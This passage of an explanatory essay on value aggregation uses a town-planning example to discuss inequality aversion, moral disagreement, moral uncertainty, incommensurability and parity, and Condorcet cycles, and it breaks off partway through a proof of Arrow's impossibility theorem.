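People also disagree about how much total welfare to give up for a more equal distribution. Economists call the willingness to make this trade inequality aversion. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) contrasts two classic positions. Utilitarians compare average utility, while the max-min rule, associated with John Rawls, compares the utility of whoever is worst off. If one policy gives two people utilities of 1 and 9 and another gives them 4 each, utilitarians prefer the first and followers of the max-min rule prefer the second. But both prefer a third policy, giving 4 and 7, to the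 one giving 1 and 9, even though the second person gets less.

Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, identify the general form of such partial agreement. They require a ranking to favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, to favour transfers from better-off to worse-off people, to give no influence to people whom a choice doesn't affect, and to have no sudden jumps. They prove that an incomplete ranking with these properties places one option at least as high as another exactly when every formula in some set does. Each formula converts everyone's utility in the same way and adds up the results, and a further gain never counts for more as a person becomes better off. The formulas differ in how quickly further gains lose value, which they interpret as disagreement in society about inequality aversion.

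People may settle on the same policy for different reasons. In climate economics, the social discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 2% a year, a benefit of 100 euros in fifty years counts as about 37 euros today. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found that philosophers as a group strongly supported a rate of 2%, which most economists also back. They also found that this agreement hid important ethical differences. Their survey was small, with 29 philosophers according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

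A standard formula shows how that can happen. It multiplies the growth rate of consumption by a measure of inequality aversion, then adds the rate at which someone discounts future welfare just for being later. Suppose two people expect consumption to grow by 1%. One discounts future welfare by 1% and has an inequality aversion of 1, which gives 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%. The other counts future welfare in full but has an inequality aversion of 2, which gives 0% + 2 × 1% = 2%.

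### Is one weighting correct?

Ana and Cleo are too far apart for any of this to bring them to one plan. At least one of them may be wrong. Moral realists believe that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If the correct weight on wildlife were 0.55, B would be the best plan and Ana and Cleo would both be mistaken, just as people can be wrong about the age of the Earth. Realists might explain why such mistakes last by suggesting that Cleo plays football and is swayed by self-interest, or that Ana has never examined her views systematically. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that people have done secular moral reasoning for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

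The hardest cases for realists are disagreements that would persist even in the best conditions people could hope for. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich suggest one, drawing on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who attribute certain kinds of violence in the American South to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They trace this culture to settlers from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliating helped protect a family's cattle. Doris and colleagues argue, tentatively, that ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the moral difference between North and South. But nobody knows whether the difference would remain if both sides reflected carefully.

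If many disagreements are like this, a realist may have to say that a correct weight exists but nobody can discover it. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau calls the view that moral facts are inaccessible "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". Some realists concede instead that certain questions have no determinate answer. The philosopher Don Loeb objects that the questions most likely to be indeterminate are not the ones that experts dispute most fiercely, because competent people would probably notice that a question had no answer and stop holding confident views about it.

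Relativists hold that a moral judgement is true or false only by somebody's standards, so A can be best by Ana's standards and D by Cleo's. In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore objected to a simple version of this view, which says that people who call something right or wrong are only reporting their own attitudes. If so, Ana and Cleo could accept each other's statements as true and would have nothing to dispute, yet they plainly disagree. A relativist can answer that they disagree in what they want, since the town can't build both A and D on one site. This explains why they argue, but makes it harder to see why Ana should think Cleo is mistaken.

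The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin thought the conflict lies in the values themselves. "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together," Berlin wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. The essay calls the idea of a whole containing every good thing incoherent as well as unattainable. The town lacks a plan at (10, 10) only because nobody has designed one, whereas no design could fully provide both liberty and justice, to take two of the values that concerned Berlin. According to The New York Review of Books, Berlin meant this as a universal truth about human values, not as scepticism.

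Even if no option can be perfect on every value, one may still be the best. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point, which Harvard Political Review's *Grasping at the Grail* explains with the example of affirmative action. People who have considered the arguments and find neither side more convincing can say that they are uncertain, but the claim that there is no right answer needs its own argument.

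Rawls explained why disagreement lasts, but didn't decide whether there is a correct answer. *Political Liberalism* (1993) lists sources of reasonable disagreement, which Rawls called the burdens of judgement. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, concepts are vague in hard cases, and people who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. How they weigh them also depends on their whole experience of life, which varies widely in a modern society. Cleo may have grown up in a flat with nowhere to play, and Ana beside a marsh that a developer drained. Rawls concluded that reasonable people can disagree without any of them being selfish, biased or ignorant, and that they shouldn't use state power to impose their whole outlook on one another.

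Why should Ana remain confident in her weight of 0.8 if she accepts that Cleo is as careful and well informed as she is? The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone else denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think herself mistaken. By this principle, Ana doesn't know that A is best. Other philosophers think that people may keep a considered view when someone equally competent disagrees. Since these philosophers are competent too, McGrath's principle may imply that she doesn't know the principle is true.

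### When nobody can tell which option is best

If the correct weight is 0.55 but nobody can prove it, then B is the best plan, but the council can't show that it is. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is equally correct, then no plan is best, because D, B and A each come first for some of those weights. The two cases might sound the same in a council meeting, with careful people defending different plans and nobody able to refute the others.

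Wang draws a similar distinction using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Better predictions might make the choice easier, but Wang, like most philosophers who work on such choices, thinks it would remain hard even if the student knew exactly how much he could contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. A minority think the remaining difficulty is also a kind of ignorance, because the student still wouldn't know which option is better.

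One option can also be the best even when more than one weight is correct. If every weight from 0.45 to 0.6 is equally correct and all others are wrong, B is the best plan under all the correct weights. So someone who doubts that morality could determine a weight to two decimal places can still believe that the town has a best plan.

### Whether reflection makes values converge

Further thought might bring Ana, Ben and Cleo close enough to choose the same option, even if their weights still differed. Suppose each round of discussion moved everyone's weight halfway towards 0.5. After two rounds, Ana's would be 0.575, Ben's about 0.51 and Cleo's 0.425, and all three would choose B.

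Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about the long-term future, gives several reasons to doubt that reflection will work like this. People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, so they may still disagree about what to use them for. Some agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but will be far apart after 100 miles.

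The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination. Some realists think the truth does, and cite questions such as slavery, which people once debated intensely and now largely agree on. Forethought accepts that beliefs are more likely to converge if realism is true, but expects the truth to be so far from what people want that many wouldn't act on it.

If realism is false, Forethought sees little reason to expect people to agree on which goods matter, how to trade them off, or how quickly extra amounts lose value, even if they had superintelligent AI advisers that could correct their factual and logical errors. Ana's and Cleo's weights contain no such errors. Ana and Cleo might also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how far to trust their first intuitions over a simpler theory.

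How much people's weights need to converge depends on the options. In the town example, any weight between 0.4 and 2/3 selects B. With the quarter-disc of attainable scores described earlier, any difference in weights would give people different favourites, though the resulting loss might be small. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would lose only about 2% of the best attainable total if the council used 0.6. Forethought's pessimism depends on a separate argument that small differences in values can lead to very large losses, because only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value.

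### Spreading confidence over several moral views

Suppose a councillor thinks that either Ana's weights or Cleo's are correct and considers each equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several ways to choose, including following whichever view seems most likely. But if the councillor became 51% confident in Ana's view, this rule would select A, however bad A was according to Cleo's view.

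Many philosophers prefer to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness measures how strongly a moral view supports an option. The councillor multiplies each view's score for an option by the probability that the view is correct, then adds the results. Using the totals in the residents' table, A gets half of 8.4 plus half of 3.6, which is 6. C and D also get 6. B gets the highest score, 7, because it does fairly well on both views, although neither ranks it first.

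The single best option this gives under moral uncertainty depends on a choice of scale. In the table each resident's weights add up to 1, which is only a convention. The councillor could instead assume that a recreation point is worth 1 on both views, which makes a wildlife point worth 4 on Ana's view and 0.25 on Cleo's. Or the councillor could assume that a wildlife point is worth 1 on both views, which makes a recreation point worth 0.25 on Ana's and 4 on Cleo's. Neither choice changes how Ana or Cleo ranks the plans.

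| Assumption about the two views | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each view's weights add up to 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | B |
| A recreation point is worth 1 on both | 23.25 | 23 | 17.63 | 14.25 | A |
| A wildlife point is worth 1 on both | 14.25 | 20.75 | 19.88 | 23.25 | D |

The councillor's even split between the two views can therefore support any of the residents' three favourites. To choose among them, the councillor needs an exchange rate between the views, just as the council needed one between wildlife and recreation. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the rule only for views whose numbers are already comparable.

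Philosophers have proposed several ways to find the rate, such as looking for a good that two theories value equally. This works best when the theories clearly share a value, such as welfare, and differ only over whether something else, such as beauty, also matters. Ana and Cleo share two values, and the rate depends on which one the councillor holds fixed. It is less clear what utilitarians and followers of Kant could hold fixed, and some moral theories don't measure choiceworthiness in numbers.

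Another proposal, by Ted Lockhart, gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst available options. The exchange rate between theories then depends on which options are on the list, as it did when the council rescaled its scores. Someone who uses this method for a series of decisions can make choices that together are worse, by every theory they take seriously, than others they could have made. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord avoid this by equalizing how widely each theory's numbers vary over all possible options. But this requires deciding how much weight to give each of infinitely many possible options, and there may be no principled way to do that.

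Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* would have the councillor ask how much they would want each plan if Ana's view were true, and how much if Cleo's were. This measures both views by the strength of the councillor's own desires. It could settle the choice for one person, but two councillors with the same confidence in each view might have different desires and choose different plans. A public body also has to justify its decisions to people who don't share those desires. Van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* rejects expected choiceworthiness as a procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable, partly because it is hard to justify and partly because moral theories aren't comparable.

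The councillor may be unsure which of these methods is right, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks the whole project fails because of this regress. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the methods' rankings of the options converge as one goes up the levels of uncertainty.

Even if all the councillors agreed on a scale, they might differ in their confidence in the two views. When each view's weights add up to 1, a councillor whose confidence in Ana's view is between 1/3 and 7/9 would choose B. One who is 90% confident in Ana's view would choose A, and one who is 90% confident in Cleo's would choose D.

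## Can one person's own values fail to pick out a best option?

In the examples so far, each person had an exact weight or level of confidence, from which we could calculate their best plan. Many people have nothing so exact. A resident may accept every score in the town's table, care about both wildlife and recreation, and still be unable to rank the closed reserve against the sports fields. There is a short argument for thinking that such a person does not find the two plans equally good.

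### The small improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone, here called Leo, who must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the example to introduce the small improvement argument. Let L be the legal career, M the musical career, and L+ the same legal career with an extra $1,000 a year.

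1. Neither L nor M is better than the other. Leo has compared the income, the hours and the work itself, and neither career comes out ahead.
2. L+ is better than L, because it is the same job with more money.
3. L+ is not better than M. The extra $1,000 doesn't settle a choice between law and music.
4. So L and M are not equally good. If they were, anything better than L would also be better than M, and L+ would be better than M, which contradicts the third premise.

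If two options are equally good, a small improvement to either one makes it better than the other. If Leo were choosing between a ten-euro note and two five-euro notes, one extra cent on either side would settle the choice. A much larger addition does not settle his choice between careers L and M, so they are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, they are incommensurable in Raz's sense.

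Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, uses "incommensurability" differently, only for values that no common unit can measure. Chang traces the idea to the Pythagoreans' discovery that whole numbers cannot express the ratio between a square's side and its diagonal. We can still rank things that have no common unit. For example, a lifetime's achievement adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie does, even though no unit measures both.

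The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks Leo's values must rank the two careers has to reject a premise. Critics usually reject the first or the third.

### Is one career better without Leo knowing it?

Perhaps one of the careers is better and Leo can't tell which. If his uncertainty about their worth amounts to many thousands of dollars a year, a raise of $1,000 won't remove it, and he will hesitate over L+ just as he did over L. His hesitation would then reflect his uncertainty and wouldn't show that the careers can't be ranked. Some philosophers add that the logic of words like "better" requires that, of any two things, one be at least as good as the other.

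Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes someone who tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea tastes better than the first cup, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance is unlikely to explain these judgments, because the drinker knows how each drink tastes to them, which is all the relevant information.

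A defender of the ignorance view can accept this and reply that careers are not like drinks, since people are often wrong about which life would suit them. For such cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members study all the written work, consult experts around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks they have evidence that neither is better, rather than just a lack of evidence that one is. This example is less convincing than the drinks, because a careful search might also find no winner if one philosopher were only slightly more talented. The drinks example is enough to show that a person's ranking can have gaps, but it is less clear how many hard choices resemble it.

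### Is "better" just vague?

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement about a particular pair. Suppose a single dollar a year can never turn a legal career from worse than M into better than M. Law is worse than M at a low enough salary and better at a high enough one, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If law at that salary were as good as M, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the supposition. Law at that salary is therefore not equally good either.

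The premise about the dollar resembles a step in the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap. The paradox arises because "heap" is vague. Some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps, and counting the grains wouldn't help. If "better" is also vague, L and M may be a borderline case, in which it is neither true nor false that L is better. The first premise would then not be true, and an extra $1,000 might leave L+ in the same borderline region. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, describes one way this could happen. Several ways of weighing the relevant features may be acceptable, with one option better under some weightings and the other better under the rest.

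This view is attractive mainly because vague words exist anyway, so if vagueness explains Leo's difficulty, we don't need a separate phenomenon of incommensurability. The philosopher John Broome went further and argued that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist. Legal careers that differ only in salary can be ordered from far worse than M to far better. If those in the middle are incommensurable with M, it is false that they are better and false that M is better. The upper edge of this middle range is presumably blurred, so for some careers near it, it is false that M is better, but neither true nor false that the legal career is better.

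Broome's collapsing principle applies to these careers. If it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y, because there is some case for calling x better and none for calling y better. By this principle, every career on the blurred edge is definitely better than M, so the edge isn't blurred after all. Broome concluded that since "better" plainly has blurred edges, the middle stretch contains only vagueness, not incommensurability.

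The principle is disputed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the many published counterexamples weaken Broome's argument. In one simple counterexample, two composers are equally creative in every other respect, but only one was famous in life, and it is vague whether fame counts towards creativity. It is false that the obscure composer is more creative, but not false that the famous one is. The principle therefore implies that the famous composer is more creative, even though the two are equal if fame doesn't count. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) also presents a formal model in which vagueness and incommensurability exist together. The vagueness view can hold without the principle, and Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the view by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these choices.

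Chang objects that people may settle borderline cases arbitrarily, but not hard choices. Suppose a game requires Jack to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in a pile marked "bald" or a pile marked "not bald". Jack may as well toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But a coin toss can't settle whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than making many people very happy, and Jack and Jill can really disagree about that. Nor can it settle which of the acceptable weightings to use, because people argue about that too. A defender of vagueness could say that moral words are vague in a special way that leaves room for argument. Chang replies that defenders would have to explain this new kind of vagueness.

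### Incomparable, or on a par?

Raz accepted the argument. If L is not better than M, not worse and not equally good, then no positive comparison holds between them, and they are incomparable. Raz thought that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. People are usually indignant if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that being a companion partly consists in not ranking companionship against money, rather than in valuing it more.

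The main objection, which Chang makes in *Hard Choices*, is that if no comparison holds between two options, we can't reach a reasoned conclusion about them, yet people seem able to choose careers rationally. Raz replies that each option is supported by good reasons, so either choice is rational, and a mere wish can decide. Someone who finds a pear and a banana incomparable can take the pear because they want it. Chang answers that if the wish matters, it should have counted in the original comparison and made the pear better, and if it doesn't matter, bringing it in later changes the question. This assumes that a reason can justify a choice only when a favourable comparison backs it. Raz can deny that, since Leo can give the music as a good reason to be a clarinettist without showing that it outweighs the salary.

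Chang proposes that options like L and M are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. She supports this with a chaining argument about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can improve Talentlessi in small steps, each in a single respect, until we reach Michelangelo. Chang claims that no such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart is therefore comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo. Since "better", "worse" and "equally good" have been ruled out, some fourth relation must hold between them.

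Elson compares the chaining argument with a familiar fallacy. Someone with £1 isn't rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with £1 million isn't rich. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague, as "rich" is, the chaining argument has the same flaw, and the vagueness explains why each step looks harmless. If it has a sharp boundary, some single step crosses it. Chang's claim about small steps rules this out, but without proof. Elson concludes only that the chaining argument can't establish parity, not that parity is unreal.

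Chang accepts that small steps sometimes do matter. Suppose we can compare two outcomes for two people only by dominance. Dominance doesn't rank (10, 9) against (9, 10), but raising the second outcome's 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which dominates (10, 9), so one small step makes an unranked pair comparable. The chaining argument therefore can't show that plans are on a par when dominance is the only way to compare them. It applies only where people can balance a gain in one respect against a loss in another.

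Parity is also hard to define. Chang describes it as a difference in value that has a size but favours neither side, and compares it to the distance between London and Glasgow, 345 air miles in either direction. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that when two things differ in length or price, one is longer or more expensive, but neither city has more "distance" than the other. Carlson defines parity using only the word "better". Roughly, two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third item is better than one of them but only just fails to be better than the other (or the same with "worse" for "better").

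### One undecided person as a committee

Giving each option a range of values instead of a single number is a simple way to represent gaps in a ranking, but it can absurdly imply that a raise doesn't make a job better. Suppose Leo rates law at 60 to 80 and music at 55 to 85, and calls one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. If the raise moves law to 61 to 81, that range overlaps with 60 to 80, so L+ would not count as better than L. *Parity, interval value, and choice*, a 2005 article by Chang, gives a mathematical proof that such ranges cannot represent parity.

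A set of utility functions avoids the problem. Each function gives every option a single number, and one option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it the higher number. Suppose a resident called Dora accepts any weight on wildlife from 0.2 to 0.8, and each weight gives one utility function. As before, we only need to check the two ends of the range.

| Plan | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.8 |
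|---|---|---|
| A: closed reserve (10, 2) | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| A with a viewing platform (10, 3) | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| D: sports fields (2, 10) | 8.4 | 3.6 |

The platform makes A better at every acceptable weight, so Dora ranks the improved A above A. She ranks neither version above or below D, because D scores higher than both at a weight of 0.2 but lower at 0.8. Leo's careers show the same pattern. A's recreation score would have to rise from 2 to more than 8 before Dora ranked A above D.

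Any incomplete ranking of finitely many options can be represented this way, provided that it has no cycles and that whatever is better than a better option is itself better. To see why, take two options, x and y, that the ranking leaves unranked. We can add "x is better than y", with everything that follows from it, without creating a cycle, since a cycle would require y to be above x already. We can then fill the other gaps in the same way until the ranking is complete. We could equally have started with "y is better than x". Every unranked pair therefore has completions that disagree about it, while all completions keep the original comparisons. If we number the options in each completion from the bottom up, we get a set of utility functions that agree on exactly what the original ranking contained. (Options that are equally good can share a place.)

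Dora can't settle on one weight, and her range runs from Cleo's weight to Ana's. She therefore ranks one plan above another exactly when Ana and Cleo both do. This gives her the same front that Ana and Cleo face as a pair, though each of them has settled on a weight.

The committee means something different under each explanation. If Dora is ignorant, one member is right but she doesn't know which. She could then assign each member a probability and maximize expected choiceworthiness, provided the members share a common scale. If "better" is vague, each member represents an acceptable way of making it precise. In a third reading, from Rabinowicz, the members are the preferences a reasonable person may have. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two options are on a par if people may reasonably prefer either, so Ana and Cleo can both be reasonable.

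Dora's committee also lacks some of the resources of a real one. Her "members" cannot bargain, and she can't hold a vote among infinitely many weights without deciding how much each should count. (Real committee members may also be undecided, which makes the group's ranking more incomplete still.)

The committee can sometimes rank two options when a direct comparison of their outcomes cannot. The philosopher Caspar Hare considers a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. Let M+ be a slightly improved musical career. The first gamble gives Leo L+ on heads and M+ on tails, while the second gives him M on heads and L on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the first gamble's result is not better than the second's, because L+ is incommensurable with M, and M+ with L. But every utility function in Leo's set gives the first gamble a higher average, since L+ beats L and M+ beats M. Hare concludes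 that Leo should take the first gamble. Philosophers still disagree about this, because neither result of the toss would give Leo a reason to be glad he took it.

### Choosing when no option is best

The simplest rule for an incomplete ranking lets a person choose any option as long as no available option is better. Sen calls these options maximal. Under this rule, Dora may choose A, B, C or D, but not E. A stricter rule would allow only plans that come first on at least one acceptable weight. It would also exclude C, the wooded park, which does not come first on any weight. The first rule therefore allows Dora to choose C even though every member of her inner committee would choose something else.

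In *Hard Choices*, Chang warns that an option can be "not worse" than another simply because the two can't be compared, and doubts that this makes it rational to choose it. On this view, the permissive rule works for options that are on a par but not for incomparable ones.

A different objection applies whichever explanation is right. Suppose Leo has the better-paid legal career, L+, and someone offers to swap it for M. M is not worse, so he may accept. Later someone offers to swap M for L, which is not worse than M, so he may accept again. But L is worse than L+ because it pays $1,000 less a year, so if someone then offers to restore L+ for $100, he has good reason to accept. He then has the career he started with and $100 less, and the same offers can be repeated.

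This couldn't happen with a complete ranking. If M were exactly as good as L+, it would be better than L, and Leo would refuse the second swap. The permissive rule doesn't require him to accept either swap, but it gives him no reason to refuse the second, which leaves him worse off.

One reply is that Leo should plan ahead. If he foresees both offers, he can compare the possible outcomes of his plans, which are L+, M and L. Since L is worse than L+, the permissive rule itself excludes the plan that ends with L. He may keep L+, or take M and refuse the second offer. Refusing it doesn't go against his values, because M is not worse than L. But if the second offer comes as a surprise, he has no plan to stick to. The fungibility argument had the same limit in the case of the council's second site.

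Remembering past choices helps Leo even when later offers surprise him, because he can refuse any option worse than one he has already given up. Having given up L+, he turns down L. Broome defends the similar idea that in choosing M over L+, Leo has also chosen M over anything worse than L+. What Leo can choose then depends on his history, since another clarinettist with the same values who had never been offered L+ could take L. Broome allows Leo to change his mind if he disowns his earlier choice. Leo may then end up worse off than he could have been, but Broome thinks this is not irrational in itself. It would be puzzling, though, for Leo to endorse both choices at the same time.

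Chang replies that Leo can settle the ranking himself. When his other reasons leave two options on a par, he can commit himself to one of them, as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause, and the commitment creates a new reason. If Leo commits himself to music, M becomes better for him than L, and he has a reason to refuse the second swap. But Chang also holds that a commitment doesn't bind a person in future. Leo could drop it the next moment, so it prevents the losing swaps only while it lasts. Nothing in his earlier values favoured committing to music over law, so M is his best option only because he committed to it.

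Careers also reward persistence. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh points out that someone who keeps switching between law and music is unlikely to succeed at either, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons not to keep switching. This is a good answer for Leo, but not for someone switching between desserts, where persistence doesn't matter.

### Why dominance requires "at least as good"

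Incommensurability can also arise within a single value, or within one person's welfare. The definition of dominance must then say "at least as good" rather than "not worse", which is weaker. The two mean the same thing for numerical scores, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. But Leo's musical and legal careers are incommensurable, so the musical career is not worse than the legal one, yet not at least as good either.

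Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, use a case of Hare's to show what goes wrong if we require only that an option be "not worse". Suppose a university and a newspaper can fill three posts in three ways. For each of the three people, being a professor is incommensurable with being a journalist, and a small raise for the professor doesn't change that.

| Person | Option P | Option Q | Option R |
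|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Journalist | Professor with a raise | Professor |
| Lee | Professor | Journalist | Professor with a raise |
| Max | Professor with a raise | Professor | Journalist |

P is better than Q for Max, who gets the raise, and it isn't worse for Kim or Lee, whose jobs under the two options are incommensurable. So P is better than Q by the "not worse" rule. By the same rule, Q is better than R because Kim gains a raise, and R is better than P because Lee gains a raise, since neither change is worse for the other two people. The ranking is therefore a cycle, which is even stranger because each option creates the same three jobs and only changes who gets them.

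The "not worse" rule ignores a large change for Kim, who moves from a professorship to a newspaper. The argument for the rule is that nobody can object to P, since Max prefers it to Q and it leaves neither Kim nor Lee worse off. But on some acceptable views of Kim's interests, the move is a loss that Max's small raise might not make up for. Hedden and Muñoz conclude that if P and Q are incommensurable for Kim and Lee, that may count in favour of their being incommensurable overall. Chang, who doubts even the usual dominance principle in some cases, rejects the "not worse" version too. If a legal and a philosophical career are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one need not be better overall.

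If we require "at least as good", the cycle disappears. P is neither better than Q nor equally good for Kim and Lee, so it doesn't dominate Q. The same goes for the other pairs, so all three options are undominated.

No other example can produce a cycle either, as long as "at least as good" carries over from one comparison to the next within each respect. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x is at least as good as z in every respect and better than z wherever it is better than y, so x dominates z. A cycle would therefore require some option to dominate itself, which is impossible because nothing is better than itself in any respect. "Not worse" doesn't carry over, since L is not worse than M and M is not worse than L+, but L is worse than L+.

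## Why can no rule based on rankings always find a group's best option?

Majority voting can produce a cycle, which dominance never does. Suppose the town's planners score three plans for another site from 1 to 3 on wildlife, recreation and low cost.

| Plan | Wildlife | Recreation | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Three councillors each care about only one value. Wes cares about wildlife, so he ranks the plans X, Z, Y from best to worst. Rosa cares about recreation and ranks them Y, X, Z. Carl wants to save money and ranks them Z, Y, X. Rosa and Carl prefer Y to X, Wes and Rosa prefer X to Z, and Wes and Carl prefer Z to Y. Each plan therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such majority cycles in 1785.

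Although every councillor has a clear favourite, the majority does not. All three plans are undominated because each has the highest score on one value. Weighting the values equally produces a tie, since each plan's scores add up to 6.

If the council votes on two plans at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. If X faces Y first, Y wins but then loses to Z. Starting with X against Z makes Y the final winner, and starting with Y against Z makes X the final winner. Whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three plans without changing anyone's mind.

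Earlier writers had looked for a better rule than majority voting by studying particular rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed conditions that any good rule should meet. In 1951, he published a proof that no rule based on rankings meets them all when two or more people rank three or more options.

### Arrow's conditions

An aggregation rule combines everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. x R_i y means that person i thinks x is at least as good as y, and x P_i y means that person i thinks x is better. R and P without a subscript stand for the group's ranking. Each person's ranking is complete and may contain ties. It is also transitive, so if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It doesn't show how much better one option is than another.

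| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | There is an R for every list R_1, …, R_n of complete, transitive rankings |
| Group ranking | The group's ranking is complete and transitive | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | If x P_i y for every i, then x P y |
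| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y | If R_i and R′_i agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y |
| No dictator | Nobody's preferences always prevail | There is no person d such that x P_d y always implies x P y |

The case for an unrestricted domain is that a town chooses its voting rule before it knows what people will want. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations, and the rule must handle them all. Some groups don't need a rule that general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of people dividing a pie who each care only about the size of their own slice. Their rule never has to handle someone who wants less pie. Some restrictions of this kind are enough to prevent majority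 cycles.

Arrow first defended a complete and transitive group ranking as part of choosing rationally. The economist James Buchanan objected that a group isn't a person, so we shouldn't expect its preferences to have the structure of one person's. Arrow then gave a different reason, that a group's choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to reach it. Without transitivity, as in the votes on X, Y and Z, the choice can depend on the order in which the options are compared.

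Arrow thought the Pareto principle could be disputed only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". The independence condition has been harder to defend. Arrow argued that if a candidate dies after voters have ranked everyone, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. But the condition is about what happens when voters' rankings change, and a candidate's death doesn't change them.

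Arrow later defended independence by arguing that we can't observe people's preferences about options that aren't available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that independence also excludes preferences about available options. When comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush in the US presidential election of 2000, it makes sense to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, but independence also requires us to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. A stronger argument for independence is that rules without it tend to reward voters who misreport their rankings.

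The ban on dictators seems the least controversial condition, although a dictator in Arrow's sense needn't have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts his neighbor's preferences. The two of them win every majority vote, so Zelig is a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only follows. An unrestricted domain excludes this case because the rule must then handle every combination of rankings, including those in which Zelig disagrees with everyone else.

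Majority voting meets all the conditions except transitivity. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule that compares every pair of options and meets the other conditions will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle through all the options. This is worse than a cycle of only three options, because a fourth might still beat those three.

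### Why the conditions lead to a dictator

The usual proof shows that power must narrow to one person. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) gives a short version, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a longer one. Here, "the town" means everyone and "a group" means any set of residents. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the town's ranking puts that option higher, whatever other people think. The Pareto principle makes the town decisive.

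We first show that a group that can win on one pair of options can win on every pair. Suppose the town ranks x above y whenever everyone in group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Let z be any third option. Now imagine that everyone in G ranks x first, y second and z third, while everyone else puts y first and ranks x and z in any order.

- The town ranks x above y, because G wins on that pair.
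- The town ranks y above z, because everyone does.
- By transitivity, the town ranks x above z.

The people outside G could have ranked x and z in any way. Independence means that only people's rankings of x and z relative to each other can affect how the town ranks those two. The town must therefore rank x above z whenever everyone in G does, so G is decisive for x over z.

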